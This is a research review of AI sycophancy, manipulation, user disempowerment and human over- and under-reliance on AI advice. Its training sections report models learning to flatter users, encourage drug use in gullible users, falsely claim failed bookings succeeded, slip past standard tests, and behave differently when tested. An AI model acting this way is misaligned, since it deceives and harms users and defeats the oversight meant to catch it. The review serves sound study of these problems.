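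The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness, which would separate purposeful from incidental manipulation. They treated covertness only as a rough guide, because some manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, can be done openly. An assistant that had learned from ratings to flatter users, though nobody intended it to, would be hard to classify under this reading.

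People who test models have practical reasons to study the process as well as the outcomes. Before release they can observe what a model writes, but they can't follow its future users' lives, and it would be unethical to cause serious harm in an experiment. Outcomes also depend on the person, since advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. Google DeepMind's experiments therefore measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

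### Agency, autonomy and situational disempowerment

Susser and colleagues identify the harm of manipulation as a loss of autonomy. Philosophers often divide autonomy into two conditions, competence and authenticity. Competence means being able to think through a choice and act on it, and authenticity means that the values behind the choice are one's own. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe a hiring manager who uses an AI system to cut 250 applications to a shortlist of five or six. She is committed to treating candidates fairly, but if the system is biased, she may break that commitment without knowing it. Agency overlaps with autonomy but differs from it, because people can be very effective in pursuing aims that someone else has pressed on them.

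*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a definition that can be applied to individual conversations. It counts people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. By values it means lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

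Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. He might instead know the facts and care about the forest, but the assistant might subtly pressure him to accept that economic needs should come first. Then his value judgement would no longer be his own. Or he might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write his public comment. If the comment failed to express his position, his action would not fit his values. In the first two cases, the assistant could also lead him to favour protecting land that he would otherwise have been willing to see developed.

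This definition concerns what happens in a situation, not what the person is able to do. The man who submitted the wrong comment could still have written a good one himself. The definition also leaves aside how much power people have over their circumstances. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is situationally empowered, while a deceived millionaire is not. The gradual disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and colleagues is that whole societies could lose influence over their economies and cultures as AI displaces people.

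The first condition is very broad. Any false belief counts to some extent, so an assistant that makes an ordinary factual mistake slightly disempowers its user. The second condition is hard to observe, because a conversation seldom shows what someone's values were beforehand. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rated conversations for their potential to disempower people.

### Whether dependence reduces agency

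A single bad conversation need not leave any lasting effect. The worry about dependence is that repeated use of an assistant weakens people's capacities. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agency requires certain capacities, such as weighing evidence and working out what one wants.
2. People gain and keep these capacities by exercising them.
3. AI assistants take over the exercise.
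4. So people who depend on assistants lose agency.

Sharma and colleagues' example of navigation limits the first premise. People who use GPS instead of learning to steer by the stars lose a skill, but they can still decide where to go and get there. On this view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. Buijsman and colleagues likewise see little to regret when programmers become worse at writing code alone, as long as they write better code with an assistant's help. When drafting a difficult message, the office worker could hand over the spelling without losing agency, but perhaps not the choice of what to say.

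Navigation also shows how much support the second premise needs. A navigator who never takes a star sight will forget how, just as Bainbridge's plant operators lost their manual skills. Judgement may be different, because people practise it all day. Someone who lets an assistant handle her quarrels at work still has to weigh evidence and decide what matters when she talks to her children or reads the news. It is an open question whether that practice carries over to quarrels at work.

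The third premise seems weaker when applied to medical advice. A patient who follows a doctor's diagnosis and advice usually keeps her agency, because she decides to seek help, says which side effects she could not live with, and can ask for a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of children who defer to their parents and adults who willingly give someone authority over them. They consider such deference disempowering only if it distorts people's beliefs or leads to judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

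Deferring to a doctor can still go wrong. In an early philosophical account of manipulation, Faden, Beauchamp and King described a patient who doubts that he should take a drug but agrees because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He leaves no more of the diagnosis to the doctor than a willing patient does, but the decision is less his own. So it matters both which part of a task people hand over and whether they do so freely. The comparison with doctors also makes AI assistants look somewhat better than they are, because doctors need a licence and answer for their mistakes, and patients know roughly where a doctor's expertise ends.

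The extended-mind view challenges the conclusion. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes new information in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. They argued that the notebook serves as his memory and is therefore part of his mind. If they are right, any measure of people's abilities should include their tools. Someone with a good assistant may then have gained agency, even if she can now do less without it. Buijsman and colleagues accept a milder claim, that depending on technology for one task often gives people more autonomy in pursuing larger goals.

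Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, but an assistant produces claims that its user has never examined, and they can change with the wording of the question. Otto also trusts his notebook automatically, and anyone who trusted an assistant that way would follow it when it was wrong. Buijsman and colleagues add that using a tool skilfully depends on noticing when it fails. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to spot when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, but AI systems usually give no such sign.

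The remaining, narrower argument is that dependence reduces people's agency when they hand over judgements about what is true or what matters to an assistant that isn't a reliable substitute for their own judgement, and get too little practice at making such judgements elsewhere. Buijsman and colleagues think changes in values are a more serious danger than lost skills. People can often recover a skill by practising again, but those whose values have shifted may not notice, and part of them may resist changing back.

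### Paternalism and regret

Suppose a developer decided that its assistant should no longer write messages about personal quarrels. The office worker could reasonably object. She is an adult who hates writing such messages and would rather spend the evening with her children. Overriding her choice for her own good would be paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues' own principles support her objection, since they include a warning that an AI risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgements with its own, however good the intention.

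One reply is that protecting people from choices they later reject would hold them to their own standards rather than the developer's. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant came to regret it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

But regret is an imperfect guide. People may blame the assistant when a message is badly received, even if it expressed exactly what they meant. People who were glad of the help have less reason to report back, so regrets alone can't show whether a restriction would have helped more users than it frustrated. And regret is least likely when influence has changed people's values, because they will judge their choices by the new ones.

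Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand as well. A social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This would catch some changes that people no longer regret. But it assumes one can compare the judgements of a person's earlier and later selves, which philosophers dispute.

The case for protection is stronger when users can decline it. Before drafting a message, the assistant could ask the office worker what she wants from her colleague, or point out that it has heard only her side. Like a nutrition label, this would give her something to think about, and she could still ask for the draft and send it.

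## Tests of model behaviour without human participants

Researchers can test a model for flattery without recruiting participants. They write messages like those a user might send, collect the replies and grade them, usually with the help of another model. This lets them run thousands of exchanges before a model is released, and even train a model to behave badly without hurting anyone. Such tests measure how often a model flatters or manipulates (its propensity), but not how far this changes people's beliefs or actions (its efficacy), because no participant reads the replies.

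### How approval becomes flattery

Flattery can enter at each of the three steps of training on human approval: the raters' comparisons, the preference model and reinforcement learning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined all three in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, mostly using Anthropic's data and models.

GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared, using 23 features such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

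For the second step, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that convincingly agreed. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because each flattering reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

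The third step had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Some kinds of flattery became rarer when the researchers instead drew several answers from another model and kept the highest-scoring one. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

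Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the third step makes flattery worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user has said something false, every agreeing answer scores a, and every correcting answer scores c. Then:

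Odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β(a − c))

Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and agreement scores half a point higher, which corresponds to raters choosing it 62% of the time. After training, the model agrees 29% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 4. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If the model almost never agreed with the false statement before training, training has little agreement to amplify.

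How far raters lean towards agreement seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right. The collections differed most on false claims about morals or relationships, the category closest to the office worker's quarrel. The margin for these claims was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to capture diverse values. This is evidence against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere. However, the researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, and Shapira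 and colleagues' formula is a reason not to dismiss small margins.

Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't remove the problem of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 attractive values, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected this effect. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

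### Sycophancy in late 2026

In 2023 flattery was easy to find. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Recent results vary much more between models.

Developers publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, although excessively discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. The earlier Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, according to a summary of the company's figures, *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026). Anthropic was testing its own products, and a relative drop doesn't show how many replies still flatter users.

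Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, sent 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement to each of 14 models from several companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Newer models have since replaced these, and two of the 14 are Meta's own. The rate at which replies failed to challenge a claim when they should have ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It was highest for users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, averaging 34.2% across the models, compared with 14.0% for the most open users.

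When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, the rate rose in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An assistant that keeps notes on the office worker may therefore be more likely to take her side, but the test used invented people and doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

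Other recent tests are less encouraging than Anthropic's. Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (2026) describes a Stanford study that retested 50 known model behaviours on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users objected.

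Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as sycophancy. Counting every changed answer penalises a model for accepting a valid correction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore separates regressive sycophancy, where the model drops a right answer, from progressive sycophancy, where it drops a wrong one. Its test supports each objection with an invented journal article. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the regressive measure, but it would also keep its wrong answers when a user corrected them. The tests share no common scale, so they don't establish whether sycophancy has fallen overall. There is better evidence for large differences between models than for any trend.

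### Training on users' own ratings

Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question. Ratings from users are cheaper, but users have a stake in the answer, and the assistant can learn about them from the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that training on user feedback can lead a model to manipulate and deceive particular users.

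They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other models play the users and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. There were four settings:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and only the assistant could see the error.
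- Users asked whether to try something risky for the first time.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Within a few rounds the assistant was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through, because the simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

Realistically, not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so in the therapy setting the researchers made only some users exploitable. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the rest appropriate advice. This earned the most reward because the two groups approved of different answers. The result also held when the notes didn't say who was gullible.

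Such a model is hard to detect, because after training with 2% exploitable users it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

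The harmful behaviour also emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers had decided in advance that some users would reward harm, so their study shows only that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation if such users exist. It doesn't show how many real people would give such ratings, or whether any released assistant behaves this way.

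Developers have since seen a milder form of this problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in public use, found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. A model trained to predict those ratings would score pleasantries above useful answers. The team did not train directly on the predictions and used them only as an extra signal when ranking candidate answers. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after relying too heavily on users' immediate reactions.

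### Benchmarks for manipulative design and user agency

*DarkBench* (2025) tests for flattery and five other "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own interests. The other five are favouring the developer's products, encouraging users to keep coming back, posing as human, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while presenting the result as a rephrasing. An assistant would be sneaking if the office worker asked it to shorten a complaint and it returned an apology.

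*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's agency. Language models write the users' messages and grade the replies. Assistants score well if they ask clarifying questions, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, keep social boundaries and avoid manipulating the user's values. If the office worker said that she cares more about keeping the peace than about being right, and asked for a message that reflects this, an assistant that tried to talk her into being more assertive would score badly on the last criterion.

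The assistants gave low to moderate support overall, and more capable models didn't consistently do better. Anthropic's models did best across the six behaviours but worst at avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that an overall score would have hidden. The behaviours can also conflict. Someone who wants a finished letter may see encouragement to learn as interference with her choice. Each score therefore depends on what its designers consider good help, and *DarkBench* acknowledges that its definitions and prompts may reflect its creators' biases. Developers have since replaced the models originally tested in the two benchmarks, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to current assistants.

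### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. Their own test subtracts points for wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it on new models and also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

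Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has a rate of 4%, among the lowest in the test. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it doesn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, even though most of its answers are right.

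Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, have those two rates, and never give partial answers.

| | Rate of 57% | Rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 171 | 12 |
| No answer | 129 | 288 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 20% | 2% |

The two models have the same amount of knowledge, but the first will mislead a user about 14 times as often if she accepts every answer. The second will more often give her no answer. Someone who has learned from one model how far to trust "AI" will therefore trust the other too much or too little.

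A low rate also doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test despite its much higher rate because it answers many questions correctly, but users would still need to check its answers on obscure subjects.

The rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest ones in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores without any change in the models. Developers can also revise their own figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

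### Simulated users and automated judges

Simulated users behave as their designers tell them to. Williams and colleagues found Llama-3-8B-Instruct too unrealistic to rate replies in one of their settings, so they used another model there. The simulated users in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study sent one fixed message and never reacted to the reply. This makes models easy to compare but leaves out anything that develops over a long conversation. Neither kind of simulated user can show later effects, such as regretting an email after a week or growing attached to an assistant over several months.

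Automated judges also make mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 replies, or 92%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that rarely flatters from one that flatters half the time. The difference of three percentage points in their training experiment is less reliable, because it could partly reflect the grader making more errors on one style of answer. Subtle behaviour is even harder to grade. The judges in Williams and colleagues' study recognised open encouragement of drug use but often missed the subtler steering away from bookings.

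A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well they work, so even a perfect count of manipulative replies wouldn't show how many people they influence. The office worker might dismiss lavish praise but believe a calm, plausible but mistaken guess about why her colleague missed the deadline.

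## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI answers

To study how people respond to wrong AI answers, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave them some for puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

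Shaw and Nave registered their predictions and then ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who each answered about seven puzzles (9,593 trials in total). Most participants could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

| Puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
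|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong. People opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles, so these averages include many answers they gave without asking it. When they did ask, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over some of the work but keep thinking about the problem.

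The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it affected their answers only when they opened it, then asking it lost them a right answer about 27 times in 100. By the same calculation, asking it when it was right gained them one about 46 times in 100.

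Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the others.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether people worked alone, had a chatbot that was right or had one that was wrong. It did not reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when its answers were correct and 12.1% when they were wrong, compared with 46.9% for people who worked alone with no time limit.

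In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the ordinary condition. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it told them. But rewards and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong, they did 19 points worse than they did alone, compared with 12 points worse in the ordinary condition. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

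People who said they trusted AI were the most likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, were less likely to follow them. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so a good experience with the chatbot may have raised their trust.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in writing, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, whereas Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether people would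 rather give no answer.

In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, and confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The AI therefore led some people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

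Other participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In the fourth of the five experiments, the researchers repeated these terms before every question. People with the AI declined 8% of the time, while people without it did so 41% of the time. If one counts correct answers as a share of all six questions, the average person lost about 36 cents with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

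When people had access to the AI, having money at stake made them ask it less often and answer more accurately, so some of them could do better when they tried. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but it didn't in any of the three experiments that tested this. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as a search engine might. Without money at stake, people who saw the AI's answer declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those who didn't.

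Under these payment terms, answering makes sense whenever one thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong. Someone who has found AI assistants reliable elsewhere could reasonably think so here, but the researchers had made sure that this expectation was false. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question when the researchers tested them, but often got the others right. With one of those models, answering more questions could have improved people's results.

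### Doctors and diagnostic advice

Doctors have the expertise to check an AI's answer and good reasons to do so. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations.

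The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The course therefore didn't fully protect them from flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

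*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rated 50 mammograms, using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. The effect was smaller for very experienced readers, but they still rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

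In other trials, researchers make the AI as good as they can and compare people using it with the AI working alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six cases each. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. Access to the model barely improved the doctors' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

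Clinicians improved more with a similar model in a follow-up by some of the same researchers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources. With the AI, they averaged 85% if they saw its analysis first and 82% if they gave their own first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it. The model had scored about as well alone in the earlier trial, so how the work was arranged probably explains much of the improvement, though the two trials tested different doctors.

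The clinicians improved a great deal with the AI's help but did not score measurably higher than the AI alone. In the group that answered first, the AI led to better scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and worse scores in 8%. The study used an old model and written cases, which leave out most of what a doctor does, such as examining the patient and deciding what to ask.

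People with less expertise have more to gain from good advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students worked on cases with or without a model. Those with it put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of those without it did. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports gains for less experienced doctors but none for specialists. Much the same people seem to be the most misled by a bad model, because they have the least knowledge to check its answers against.

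### Rejecting good advice

The classic evidence of underreliance comes from forecasting. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. One task was to predict how well business students would do from their applications. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human. The researchers named this "algorithm aversion". This behavior fits the strict definition of underreliance, because people rejected the better forecaster after seeing evidence that it was better.

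Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", which looks like the opposite. Participants made an estimate, such as how popular a song would become, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

A standard measure in such experiments is the weight of advice:

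Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, hears advice of 160 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of one third. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically give about this much weight to advice from others, although they would usually be more accurate if they averaged the two numbers, which gives the advice a weight of one half. People can therefore prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give its advice too little weight.

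The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had no record of its performance. Appreciation for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

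If aversion begins when people see an algorithm fail, it depends on their noticing the failures. People can compare a sales forecast with actual sales at the end of the month, but they may never learn that a chatbot's plausible answer was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants stayed confident through a series of such answers. When feedback exposed the errors in the third experiment, people who consulted the chatbot still accepted 92.2% of its right answers, although Dietvorst and colleagues' result would suggest that they would rely on it less in general. One possible reason for the difference is that people can check a puzzle's solution themselves, whereas they can't check a forecast until the outcome is known.

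Trust also depends on when an error happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had supposedly classified. Some participants played military operators looking for security threats, and others social media moderators protecting children. Most participants saw the system wrongly flag one harmless image, at the start, at the end or in between.

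Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when a serious error came last. When a minor error came last, it was 3.35. It is reasonable to trust a system less after a serious mistake, since such mistakes do more harm. It is harder to justify giving a lower rating just because the mistake came last, since the system got 13 out of 14 images right in every order. But one participant who saw the error first described how the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool", and people who see the error last have no chance to see the system get later images right.

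The effect of a late, serious error was clear only in the military setting. Each participant rated their trust once, at the end, so the experiment compares groups and doesn't track changes in each person's trust. It also didn't measure whether the less trusting participants would have stopped using the system. Still, it suggests that someone could manipulate trust without improving accuracy by arranging the results so that a session ends well.

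### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference. The combinations did better on average than people working alone, so the AI was generally helping the people, but not the reverse.

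Combining people and AI tended to produce gains when the people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed the people. To see why, suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of an AI's mistakes but also replaces 10% of its right answers with wrong ones.

| Right answers from the AI, out of 100 | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 7 | +17 |
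| 90 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 98 | 1.6 | 9.8 | −8.2 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in each row, but a better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake. As models improve, people therefore have to be much more selective about overruling them to avoid making the results worse. This is a reason to take underreliance seriously, even though most of the recent experiments on chatbots test for overreliance.

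The type of task mattered too. Decision tasks, which made up most of the research, tended to show losses. For tasks such as writing or making images, MIT Sloan reports a positive average effect, significantly better than for decisions. In a decision task the person often does little except accept or reject the AI's answer, whereas in creative work the person and the AI can contribute different parts. However, far fewer experiments tested creative tasks, and the collection ends before most research on present-day chatbots began.

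*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the studies behind the meta-analysis and argues that its conclusion is too pessimistic. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had turned out right, so they couldn't learn when the AI was reliable. Experiments that did tell them had somewhat better results. Explanations were associated with gains when people also received feedback and with losses when they didn't. This is a plausible reason for the mixed record of explanations, but the experiments with and without feedback also differed in other ways. The paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

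### Remedies

Researchers have most often tried to reduce misplaced trust by explaining the AI's answers, in the hope that people will notice bad reasoning. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

The form of an AI's explanation may affect how accurate its users are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked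 alone. The other two forms did not significantly improve accuracy.

When the ranked list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other two forms. The list seems to have drawn them to its first item, even though doctors use such lists themselves to keep an open mind.

It is less certain that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to catch errors, because it also came with better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% with the first item on its list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant effect in cases where the advice was equally accurate in all three formats. Radiologists also had about three times as much to read with the reasoning as with the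 bare diagnosis.

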